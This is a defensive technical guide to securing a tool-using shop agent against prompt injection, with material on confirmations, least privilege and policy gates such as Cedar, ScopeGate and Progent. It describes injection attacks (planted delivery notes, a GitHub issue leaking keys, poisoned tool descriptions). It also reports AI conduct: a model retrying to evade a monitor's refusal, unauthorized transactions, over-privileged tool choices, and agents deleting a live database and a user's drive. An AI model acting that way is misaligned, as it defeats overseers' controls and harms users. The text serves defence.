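A developer can switch on user confirmation for particular operations in an action group. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes the exchange, which would go like this for `sendEmail`:

1. The model generates the call, with a recipient and a body.
2. Bedrock holds the call. It returns the operation and its argument values to the shop's application, with a unique ID and a question for the user.
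3. The customer chooses to confirm or deny.
4. The application sends her answer to Bedrock in its next request.
5. The email goes out if she confirmed. If she denied the request, the operation doesn't run.

The shop's website determines how much the customer sees. If it asks only "Shall I send the email?", she has no chance to notice an attack. She has a good chance if it asks "Send the details of order 1182, including your home address, to this address?" and shows the recipient. The website should take these details from the call itself and the shop's records. A summary written by the model isn't reliable, because the competition showed that attackers can make an agent act harmfully and describe its work as harmless.

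Bedrock receives the answer from the application, but not the identity of the person who clicked. The server therefore has to check that the signed-in customer gave the answer and that it was for this particular call. The forged confirmations in Google's ADK show what can go wrong without these checks.

Return of control also sends the call back to the application, but doesn't require a person to respond. Bedrock gives each call an ID, which the application must send back with the result, according to AWS's *Return control to the agent developer*. If a collaborator agent chose the call, Bedrock also identifies that agent.

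With return of control, the shop's own software decides what to do with the call. It can compare the order with the customer's login session and decline the call by returning a refusal as the result, or hold the call until an employee has looked at it. The developer switches on user confirmation for a whole operation, so a shop that wants approval only for refunds over 200 dollars could use return of control and write that rule itself.

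After a call is refused, the model can propose another. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. When Auto-review had just refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. An application should still count refusals and end the session after a few.

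OpenAI also gives its agents a confirmation policy, which instructs the model when to pause and ask the user. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and easily confused records, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests weren't specific to prompt injection, but they show that a model instructed to ask doesn't always do so. Bedrock's confirmation is more reliable in this respect because the developer sets it for the operation, so it doesn't depend on the model to ask.

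### Whom does an approval protect?

A human approval helps only if the person asked for it has a reason to refuse. In the shop, that depends on who the attacker is and who would bear the loss.

| Attack | Who loses | Does asking the customer help? |
|---|---|---|
| A planted note sends the customer's address to a stranger | the customer | Yes, if she sees the recipient |
| A planted note redirects the refund to order 2290 | the shop, and the customer while she waits | Only if she sees and checks the order number |
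| The customer asks for her neighbour's order details | the neighbour | No, she will confirm |
| The customer claims that an intact kettle is broken | the shop | No, she will confirm |

Asking the user to confirm a call helps against attacks hidden in information the agent retrieves, but a malicious customer will confirm her own fraudulent refund. To stop that refund, the shop needs to require approval from its own employee or enforce a rule in its code. The employee also needs better information than the agent had. If he sees only the customer's claim and the amount, he may approve the same refund.

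People may also approve requests out of habit. If one request in 500 is malicious, a customer who always clicks "confirm" is right 499 times, and she learns nothing from those approvals that would make her read the next request. Few published studies seem to measure how carefully people read these requests, and OpenAI's figures don't cover it. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards is hardly easier, since Dziemian and colleagues consider tool logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

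An application should therefore ask for approval rarely. Asking before every `getOrder` would train customers to click through without reading, and looking up their own orders does them no harm. An email to an address the shop has never seen is worth asking about.

### The case for using them anyway

These defences take little work to add. A developer can attach a guardrail or switch on user confirmation without rewriting the tool, and moving to a newer model may take little more than a change of setting and some testing. The drawbacks are some delay, the price of the extra model calls, and false alarms like those that hurt the detector's performance in AgentDojo. AWS lets developers adjust the filter strength to manage false alarms, and a shop can start in the mode that only reports attacks to see how many honest customers the filter would have blocked.

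Many attackers will copy text that worked elsewhere, and a current model or an ordinary filter will usually stop it. In Unit 42's test, the attackers typed their text into the chat, where Bedrock's guardrail could read it, and the guardrail blocked every attack.

The strongest reason to keep these checks is that they can catch harmful calls that every permission allows. For example, the planted note can prompt the agent to email C-309's order details to a thief. The model can prevent the leak by ignoring the note, and the customer can prevent it by noticing the strange address and clicking "deny".

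A filter is useful even when it only raises an alarm, because an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If the shop closes a customer's chat after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 0.2% chance per message has about a 1% chance of succeeding before then, compared with 86% if he could send a thousand. This works only for attempts that the filter notices, and an attacker can open new accounts. A stranger who plants delivery notes has no account to close, but the shop can delete the note, disable the tracking link and search its other orders for the same text.

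## How can an agent be given fewer privileges?

Most of the harm a tool call can do depends on choices the developer made before the conversation began. In OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the name "excessive agency" refers to a weakness that lets unexpected or manipulated model output cause damage, whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake produced it. OWASP gives three causes:

- Excessive functionality. The agent has tools it doesn't need, or a tool does more than the job requires. One of OWASP's examples is a plugin that developers tried out, replaced and forgot to remove.
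- Excessive permissions. The tool's credentials reach too far. A tool meant only to read data might log in to the database with an account that can also update, insert and delete.
- Excessive autonomy. The agent carries out high-impact actions without anyone approving them.

The shop's agent has all three. It can email anyone, its order lookup runs with access to the payment key, and it issues refunds without asking for approval.

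OWASP illustrates the remedies with an assistant that summarizes a user's email. Its plugin can also send messages, so a malicious email can get the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A plugin that can only read mail would prevent this. So would a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user must press "send" herself. Each is enough on its own, so if a developer overlooks one, the others still prevent the attack.

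Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications to third in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Its second entry, ASI02, is tool misuse and exploitation, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* summarizes as misusing legitimate tools through "unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions, or manipulated tool outputs". In an example from Fidelis Security that resembles the shop, a support bot meant to look up orders can also issue refunds because its access token allows more than the task needs.

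The categories in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) overlap. Its example of tool misuse is Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Someone used a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, to plant data-wiping instructions in the assistant itself. This could equally be called a supply chain attack (ASI04). It is more useful for a developer to ask which permission the agent could have done without than which category the attack belongs to.

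### Rebuilding the shop's agent

The shop starts with one action group, one Lambda function and one execution role that can read the orders table, fetch the payment key and send email.

The easiest tool to remove is `sendEmail`. The shop's website can send a standard receipt after each refund, so the agent doesn't need to write emails. The developer removes the tool from the action group and the email permission from the execution role. A planted delivery note can then no longer get the agent to email C-309's home address to a thief.

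Next, the shop separates reading from writing. Most customers only want to know where their parcel is, and the agent answering them needs `getOrder` but not `refundOrder`. Every customer gets the same tools from an action group, so the shop deploys two agents. The website starts the refund agent only when a signed-in customer clicks "ask for a refund" beside one of her orders. A note planted in a parcel that she only asks about can't cause a refund, because the agent reading it has no refund tool. This doesn't change the kettle case, where the customer did ask for a refund.

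A company can split an internal assistant into separate agents for different users in the same way, putting the salary tool in an agent that only HR can open. This fails if the company shares that agent too widely. Microsoft (2026) lists sharing an agent with a whole organization among ten common misconfigurations it sees in real deployments.

The third change gives each function its own execution role. On Bedrock this requires separate action groups, because each group has only one Lambda function. Both functions can read orders, but only the refund function can fetch the payment key. An attacker who finds a flaw in the lookup code can no longer use it to reach the payment key.

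AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation of generative AI autonomous agents* recommends least privilege for the agent's service role and a resource policy that lets Bedrock run the Lambda functions. Both are sensible, but neither limits what the functions' code may do once it is running, so a developer who follows the guidance could miss this step.

The fourth change is to replace free-form tools with narrow ones. If an application writes files through a tool that runs system commands, the model can run any other command too, so OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files. Snyk makes a related point with an invented help desk, whose tool for fetching customer data should have allowed only single lookups but accepted much broader requests. The agent had no reliable way to know that fetching all the related records was unsafe, because the schema allowed it.

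`refundOrder(orderId, amount)` is also broader than the shop needs. The code can read the price from the order record, so the developer deletes `amount`, and an attacker can't turn 45 dollars into 4,500. The customer has already clicked on the order, so the website can supply its number after checking that the order is hers, and the developer can delete `orderId` too. The tool becomes `refundSelectedOrder()`, with no arguments. The planted note can still influence whether the model calls it, but can't redirect the refund to order 2290.

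Finally, the shop ties the lookup function's database access to the current customer. With the orders in DynamoDB, arranged by customer ID, the shop can create a role with this permission:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "dynamodb:Query",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/orders",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
      "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["${aws:PrincipalTag/customerId}"]
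    }
  }
}
```

When C-309 signs in, the shop's login system issues a signed token with her customer ID. The lookup function exchanges the token for temporary AWS credentials tagged with her ID. The condition compares that tag with the customer ID in each query, so the database rejects a request for the neighbour's orders even if a programmer forgets the ownership check. The function's own execution role must have no access to the table, or the code could query it without the narrower credentials.

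These credentials expire after a short time, perhaps 15 minutes, so someone who finds them in a log the next day can't use them. Expiry doesn't stop an attack during the conversation, when the credentials are still valid.

| Tool | Values the model supplies | What the code may do | What an attacker gains by controlling the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `getOrder` | an order number | read the signed-in customer's orders | the record of another of her own orders |
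| `refundSelectedOrder` | none | read orders and fetch the payment key | a refund of the order she selected |

A customer who falsely claims that her kettle is broken can still get a refund. Reducing the agent's privileges can't prevent this, because the agent's job is to pay refunds on selected orders. The refund code also still needs its own protection, because the payment key works for every customer's payments.

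### How can identity reach a tool without the model writing it?

The rebuilt tools need a customer ID and an order number that the model doesn't supply. On Bedrock, an application can pass such values in two sets of attributes with confusingly similar names. AWS documents how each set reaches the Lambda function and the prompt, and AWS's *SessionState* describes what happens to them in a team of agents.

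| | `sessionAttributes` | `promptSessionAttributes` |
|---|---|---|
| How long the values last | the whole session | one turn |
| Does the Lambda function receive them? | Yes | Yes |
| How they enter the prompt | AWS documents no placeholder for them | through the `$prompt_session_attributes$` placeholder, if the template contains it |
| In a team of agents | Bedrock forwards them to every collaborator | only the supervisor uses them, if its template has the placeholder |

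AWS's example of a prompt session attribute is the user's time zone, which the model needs to work out what date "tomorrow" is. A customer ID that the model doesn't need belongs in `sessionAttributes`. AWS documents no placeholder for these values, but that doesn't guarantee they never reach the model, so a careful developer would check for the ID in Bedrock's trace, which records the prompt. Even if the model saw the ID, that wouldn't let it change the attribute.

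Session attributes, including any incorrect ones, last until the session ends. If the shop's website reused a session after one customer logged out and another logged in on the same computer, the session could still contain the first customer's ID. The server should start a new session at each login.

A Lambda function can also set session attributes in its response, so a flaw in one function can compromise any other function that trusts those attributes, even if their execution roles are separate. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the lookup code. He can't reach the payment key, but he can make the lookup function return a neighbour's ID as `customerId`. If the refund function trusts that attribute, it will treat the neighbour as the signed-in customer. Sending the correct ID with each new message doesn't prevent this, because the lookup and the refund can happen in the same turn.

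A signed token is safer if the refund function checks the signature itself, because the lookup function can't change the ID in the token without invalidating the signature. A compromised function could still substitute another customer's valid token if it had one, so tokens should expire quickly. On Bedrock, a supervisor's session attributes go to every collaborator, including those whose tools don't need the token, which is another reason to limit tokens. A token that only allows reading orders does less damage in the wrong function than one that gives access to the customer's whole account.

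OWASP goes further and recommends that, where possible, the tool act in the user's own context. Its example is a tool that reads a user's code repository after she signs in through OAuth, a standard that lets someone give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The repository service then enforces her permissions and the limits of the OAuth token, so the agent can't read a colleague's private code unless she can.

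This works well for a mailbox or a code repository, but not for a refund. The customer has no right to make the payment provider return her money, so no token from her could grant that right. The refund has to use the shop's authority. Her token can prove who asked for it, and the shop's code has to decide whether she should get it.

### Three kinds of real failure

In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on a coding agent that worked with the code-hosting service GitHub. *Tool-Composition Privilege Escalation*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes the pattern. The attacker writes instructions in a public issue, GitHub's form for reporting bugs. The agent reads the issue for background, then reads files that contain secret keys and opens a pull request with the keys in its text. Anyone can read a public pull request, so the attacker collects the keys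 there.

The agent had permission to read both the issue and the secret files, and to publish text. Removing its permission to open pull requests would have prevented this attack, but developers often want an agent to open them, and the attacker might have been able to use another tool that posts text. Denying the agent access to the files with the keys would have been better. The attacker could still have hijacked the agent, but it would have had no keys to publish.

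Least privilege also limits accidents. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live application's database in 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent evidently still had permission to delete the data, so the freeze depended on the agent following instructions. A database account that could write only to a test copy would have protected the live data.

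According to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, a developer asked Google's coding assistant in December 2025 to clear a project's cache, and the assistant deleted everything on his D: drive. The task concerned one project, but the assistant could run a command that affected the whole drive. If the operating system had confined it to the project's folder, the same mistake would not have deleted his photos and documents.

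Attacks through poisoned tool metadata are harder to contain this way. Microsoft (2026) describes one against a finance team's agent. The attacker puts instructions in an MCP tool's description, which the model reads when it decides what to call, so the agent doesn't have to open a malicious document. Microsoft says that attackers have used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026.

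The credentials at risk are the ones the agent's other tools use, so the possible loss depends on what those tools can do. If the finance agent can read every account and send messages outside the company, a poisoned tool description could lead it to do both. The attacker gets much less if the agent can read only the invoices it is checking and cannot send anything out. The company also needs to limit which tools it connects, and to review a tool's description again when the publisher changes it.

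That review can be difficult. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Ox Security analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. Ox also found that 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't verify the code, and that 82% were already malicious in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with. The 22% figure covers only flagged servers, and Ox sells security products, so these figures don't show how likely a typical server is to be malicious.

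### Will a model choose the weaker tool?

Some developers may prefer to give an agent both a narrow tool and a powerful one, and tell it to use the powerful one only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tests how well this works when there is no attacker. Its 544 simulated tasks cover areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task comes with six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any one of them can complete the task by itself. Two language models checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded the doubtful cases.

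The agent had up to five turns. When it tried a lower-privilege tool, the simulation returned a temporary failure unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The agent could then retry, switch to another lower-privilege tool or move to a higher-privilege one. A case counted as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rates for two small open models were 64.9% (Qwen3-8B) and 55.9% (Llama 3.1 8B), while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models, so these figures may not apply to their current ones.

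GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use a stronger tool after weaker ones had failed. It began with a stronger tool in only five of the 544 cases, but switched to one after a single weak tool failed in 13 cases and after two failed in 35. The test is strict, since a person who had seen two weak tools fail might also try a stronger one before a third weak one. But tools do fail in ordinary use. If `getOrder` timed out and the shop's agent also had a staff search tool, it might use that instead and retrieve every customer's records.

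Yang and colleagues tried three remedies.

Teaching agents to refuse obviously harmful tasks doesn't necessarily teach them to do harmless ones with limited access. One existing safety training method that teaches refusal cut a model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a second model, harmful behaviour also fell sharply, while over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

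The researchers prompted the models to prefer minimal privileges, avoid elevated ones unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. These instructions reduced over-privileged choices, but less so once the lower-privilege tools had started to fail.

**Training for least privilege.** Three small Qwen models were trained on examples of careful tool choice and then rewarded for finishing tasks with the weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Of the two 4-billion-parameter models, the one that reasons at length before answering ended at 18.9% and the other at 39.7%.

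The training reduced general ability only slightly. The largest drop was in Qwen3-4B's score on a test of tool use, which fell from 79.4% to 76.1%. Qwen3-8B's score on the same test barely changed.

The trained Qwen3-8B still chose a stronger tool than it needed in more than a quarter of cases. If the shop doesn't give the agent the staff search tool, the model can't choose it, however often `getOrder` fails. Training is more useful when the agent sometimes needs the stronger tool, so the developer can't remove it.

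### The costs, and what narrow tools can still do together

Removing privileges makes some honest requests fail. A customer who received one broken cup in a set of six can't get a partial refund through `refundSelectedOrder()`, because the tool refunds the whole order, so an employee has to handle her case. The agent also can't forward an invoice to her accountant, because `sendEmail` has been removed. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how common such failures would be, since they tested general ability and gave the agents tools that could always complete the task.

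The shop also has more to maintain now: two agents, two functions with their own roles and resource policies, and another role for reading one customer's orders. Each new feature may need a permission in one of these places, and the developer may discover this only when a call fails. Under a deadline, he may grant far more access than the feature needs, which would bring back the original problem with more parts to inspect.

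Tools that each have least privilege can still cause harm when an agent combines them. Suppose the shop had kept `sendEmail` but moved it to its own function, with an execution role that can't read the orders table. `getOrder` shows a customer only her own orders, including the delivery address. A reviewer could approve each tool separately, but together they could still send her home address to a thief, because the model can copy it from `getOrder`'s result into `sendEmail`'s arguments. Separate execution roles stop one function's code from accessing another function's data, but they don't stop the model from passing that data between functions.

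The number of combinations grows quickly. With n tools, the number of ordered pairs of different tools is

n × (n − 1).

A developer can find possible leaks by listing the tools that read private data and the tools that send information out, then checking each pairing of the two. If 15 tools include three of the first kind and two of the second, there are six pairs to examine. Fifteen tools form 210 ordered pairs in all, which is the basis for tianpan.co's estimate of roughly 200 two-step combinations that nobody reviewed. Most of these are harmless. Longer chains need checking as well, but they can leak data only if they end in a tool that sends it somewhere.

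Adding a new tool can reopen a leak even if the old tools stay the same. Suppose the shop later adds `trackParcel(url)`, which opens a carrier's tracking page. Although the tool only reads, a planted instruction could make the agent leak the customer's home address in the URL, the way Unit 42's investment assistant leaked a conversation. With `trackParcel(orderId)`, the code can look up the tracking number and build the carrier's URL itself.

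## Can a policy check the arguments of every call?

If the shop wants its agent to give partial refunds, the model has to supply an amount again. The refund function can check that amount itself, but a company with dozens of tools would have to write and maintain such checks in every one. It can instead put a single checkpoint between the model and the tools. Before a call runs, ordinary software compares the tool's name and arguments with written rules, then allows or refuses the call. An attacker can't persuade this software as he might persuade a model, because it applies the same rules regardless of what is in the conversation.

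### What three common frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three widely used agent frameworks and found that none authorizes calls this way by default.

LangChain and the related LangGraph look up the tool that the model named, usually check the form of the arguments, and run the tool. A developer can attach callbacks, code that runs when a call happens, but the framework uses them for monitoring, and their return values don't block the call. The developer can also add human approval, which is off by default.

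LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the framework reports this to the model and continues without recording a security event.

The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, has two controls. The developer chooses which actions the agent can take, and a restricted key limits what the toolkit can do at Stripe. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplied. The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may run further checks.

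To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system. This shows what the framework does with a bad call, but not how often a model makes one. He measured that in a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which the attack text presented the harmful action as a step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of cases on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The averages are rough because the benchmark is one person's collection of single-turn attacks, but a shop that handles thousands of chats a day has a strong reason to choose a cheaper model.

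The audit covers particular versions and doesn't report a vulnerability in any of them. A framework's developers could hardly supply the missing rule, since they don't know which customer owns order 2290. But they could make the framework block tools that move money until the application's developer has written a rule.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic built such a gate, called ScopeGate. For each call, it goes through five stages.

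1. **Scope.** Does the policy list this tool? If not, the gate refuses the call.
2. **Authorization.** Is each restricted argument on the allowlist for that argument? A valid account number that isn't on the list fails here.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, is the amount a finite number between zero and the tool's maximum?
4. **Idempotency.** If the policy requires an idempotency key, has the application supplied one? This is a unique label for a transaction, which lets the payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
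5. **Default deny.** The gate allows only calls that have passed every earlier stage, and it refuses the call if an error occurs during the checks.

When C-309 opens a chat, the shop's server could load her order numbers from the database into the allowlist. The refund of order 2290 requested in the planted note would then fail at the second stage. With a ceiling of 500 dollars, a refund of 4,500 dollars would fail at the third. But a refund of 450 dollars for the 45-dollar kettle would pass, because the tool has one ceiling for all orders. The refund function still has to compare the amount with the price.

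In the demonstration with the payout account, ScopeGate refused the call that LangChain had run. Mellafe Zuvic also reports three tests.

| Test | Calls tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get around the rules, such as lookalike characters, wrong data types and odd amounts | 48 | 0 allowed |
| Unauthorized calls from an attacking model, GLM-5.2, which learned the reason for each refusal | 29 | 0 allowed |
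| Legitimate calls | 10 | 0 refused |

The attacking model had 40 turns. Nine of its other attempts were malformed and two were harmless, and the gate allowed the harmless ones.

These samples are too small to establish much. Even if the 29 calls were a random sample of what attackers would try, zero successes would be compatible with a bypass rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. For the ten legitimate calls, the same calculation allows a false refusal rate of up to about 26%. Neither sample was random, because the person who wrote the gate also designed the tests. The payments were simulated, and a working shop would receive honest requests that its developer hadn't anticipated.

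Repeating the same calls wouldn't help either, since a deterministic gate returns the same result every time. It could still fail on an input that nobody had thought to try, and the prepared tests found one in an earlier version of ScopeGate. In computer arithmetic, NaN ("not a number") is a special value for undefined results, and any test of whether it is larger than another value is false. The earlier gate rejected amounts larger than the ceiling, so it let NaN through. The current version requires the amount to lie within the range, which NaN fails to do.

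### How AgentCore Policy decides on a refund

Amazon sells a checkpoint of this kind for agents that reach their tools through an AgentCore gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the product left preview on 3 March. A developer stores rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to the gateway. The rules are written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for permissions.

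AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a call to refund $450 for order 12345. The gateway receives the call and a signed token that identifies the user, then builds an authorization request from both.

| Part of the request | Content | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | user-123, with details such as a username and role | the signed token |
| Action | the refund tool | the tool name in the model's call |
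| Resource | the refund gateway | the gateway itself |
| Context | order 12345, amount 450 | the arguments in the model's call |

The model can't change the principal, but it chooses the action and the context.

How the application signs in to the gateway affects how useful the principal is. With OAuth, the principal can be the individual customer. With Amazon's own IAM login, it is the caller's cloud identity, with no further details attached, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. If the shop's server signed in this way, every customer would have the same principal, and the policy could not distinguish between them.

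A Cedar rule either permits or forbids a call. The engine allows a call if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise. The shop could therefore shut off every tool in an emergency by adding a single forbid rule with no conditions.

The policy also affects which tools an agent sees. When an agent requests the list of tools from the gateway, the gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny for the current user, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. The company could therefore offer the internal assistant's salary tool only to the HR department without deploying a separate agent.

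### When a rule misses its intention

Amazon's documentation contains a small example of how a rule can go wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets two requirements for a refund tool: only the user John may process refunds, and they must be "$500 or less". With the shop's names filled in, the policy looks like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___refundOrder",
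  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Suppose John, an employee, asks the agent for three refunds.

| Amount | Stated rule: $500 or less | Published condition: below 500 |
|---|---|---|
| $450 | allow | allow |
| $500 | allow | **deny** |
| $5,000 | deny | deny |

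Replacing `<` with `<=` fixes the condition. In Amazon's guide to writing policies in plain English, the requirement is "less than $500", which does match the original `<`.

This mistake blocks only a legitimate refund of exactly 500 dollars, but other gaps in the same line could matter more. The condition also permits a refund of −45 dollars, and the result would depend on how the tool handles negative amounts. If the payment tool counts in cents, the limit is 5 dollars instead of 500.

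Amazon checks new policies with Cedar Analysis, which translates rules into mathematical formulas and tests them for logical faults. It can find a rule that allows everything, or one that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It can also find a forbid rule that cancels a permit rule. But it can't detect that an author wrote "below 500" and meant to include 500, because the condition is logically consistent.

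Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy and report whether the new one allows more, which is useful because people easily misjudge the effect of an edit. In Amazon's example, a rule gives bulk discounts on every product except limited editions. Someone changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it would not have received under the old version.

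Developers can choose to ignore the findings, in which case the service checks only that the policy fits the tools' schema. They can also run the engine in a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it. If the shop tried the refund rule this way for a few weeks, the first 500-dollar refund would appear in the log as a denial, and someone could correct the rule before it affected a customer.

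### Whose order is it?

Suppose the shop changes the rule so that signed-in customers can request refunds of up to 500 dollars. The planted note gets the model to request 45 dollars for order 2290. The amount is under the limit and C-309 is a valid user, so the engine allows the call. The rule can't check whether C-309 owns the order, because an ordinary Cedar rule in AgentCore can use only the token's details and the call's arguments, and the orders are in the shop's database.

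One remedy is an interceptor, a Lambda function that the gateway runs on each request. In AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the interceptor checks a user's token, identifies the user's client company, and issues a new token limited to that company's data. The policy engine then evaluates the call, and the database separately restricts which rows the user can read. The shop could write an interceptor that looks up the order's owner and rejects the refund if the owner isn't the signed-in customer. Cedar Analysis can't check the interceptor because it is ordinary code, so the shop has to test it.

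The other remedy compares a call with earlier ones. In August 2026, Amazon added temporal policies, which can depend on what the agent has already done in the same session. Developers write them in Dogwood, a new open-source language that also accepts existing Cedar rules. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer's account, invents a different account number and transfers money to the wrong person. Both calls can pass if each is checked separately.

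AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* solves this by permitting a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The shop could adapt the rule like this:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___refundOrder",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___getOrder"::response{
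      eventResource: resource,
      output.id: context.input.orderId,
      output.price: context.input.amount
    }
};
```

The engine now permits a refund only if `getOrder` has returned that order number and that price within the past hour. For the kettle, the lookup returned order 1182 and 45 dollars, so a refund of 45 dollars passes and one of 4,500 doesn't. (A shop that wanted partial refunds would have to leave out the price and check the amount in its own code.)

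The rule works only if the lookup is safe. With the original `getOrder`, which returned anyone's order, an attacker could use the note to tell the model to look up order 2290 and then refund it, and both calls would pass. The repaired version returns only the signed-in customer's orders, so the lookup fails and the refund has no returned order to match.

### A new policy for each task

A company writes these rules in advance for every conversation the agent will have, but the right rule may depend on what the user asked. An email tool should be allowed to send to any address when the user wants to write to a new business contact, and to none when she only wants a summary of her inbox. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent learns more, while ordinary software enforces it.

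A Progent policy is a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. A condition can require an exact value, match a text pattern or allow anything. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error message, so the agent can continue the rest of the task.

In the kettle case it might work like this:

1. C-309 asks for a refund on order 1182. Before the agent has read any outside text, the model drafts a policy that allows `getOrder` for order 1182, and `refundOrder` for order 1182 with any amount.
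2. `getOrder` returns the price of 45 dollars, along with the planted note. The model proposes fixing the refund at 45 dollars. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
3. If the note also fools the model that writes the policy, it may propose allowing a refund for order 2290. This adds a permission, so it needs approval.
4. If the approver refuses, the old policy stays in force. The agent's call to refund order 2290 matches no rule, and Progent blocks it.

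Progent tells the two kinds of update apart with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. The solver can test this by looking for a counterexample, a call that satisfies the new rules but not the old ones. In step 2 there is none, because a refund of 45 dollars for order 1182 was already permitted. In step 3 there is one: `refundOrder` with order 2290. If an update removes some permissions and adds others, the solver will also find a counterexample, and it has to count as an expansion for the protection to hold.

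Without approval, therefore, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that proposes the updates, but the first policy may still be wrong. If the model's first draft allowed refunds on any order, the attack in the note could work without expanding the policy.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that on both benchmarks the agents remained as useful as before.

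These results are much stronger evidence than ScopeGate's few dozen calls, but they depend partly on whether Progent refuses all the expansions, sends them to a person or approves them all. Refusing them all would break tasks in which the agent has to discover what to do next. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. To carry out the list, the agent must post a summary of recent emails on Slack, which requires three more tools. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox.

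Alice's list and the attacker's email both reach the agent as tool results, and both lead to a request for more permissions. The person approving these requests has to tell which one is legitimate. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the approver wouldn't be asked constantly. An attacker who could forge an email from Alice might still get approval.

Progent also assumes that the user is honest. If a customer asks for 4,500 dollars back on a 45-dollar kettle, the model may write a policy that permits that refund. Progent partly addresses this with generic policies, which apply to every task whatever the user says. The shop could use one to set a maximum refund.

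### Who should write the rules?

Mellafe Zuvic would reject Progent's approach. He argues that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if the model produced it long before the conversation. Otherwise, the text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule meant to catch it.

An attacker can influence the policy if the model reads strangers' text while writing the rules, as Progent's does after each tool result. The solver and the approval step remove most of that risk. The ban on using a model beforehand seems too strict. If an employee gives a model the company's refund rules and reviews the resulting policy, no attacker has had a chance to influence it. The model may misread the rules, but a programmer may also misread them.

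Amazon offers this kind of drafting, which AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes. A model splits a company's written rules into single requirements and sets aside those the policy language can't express. It translates the rest, and a compiler checks that each policy is well-formed and refers to tools and fields that exist. If the compiler finds an error, the model tries again.

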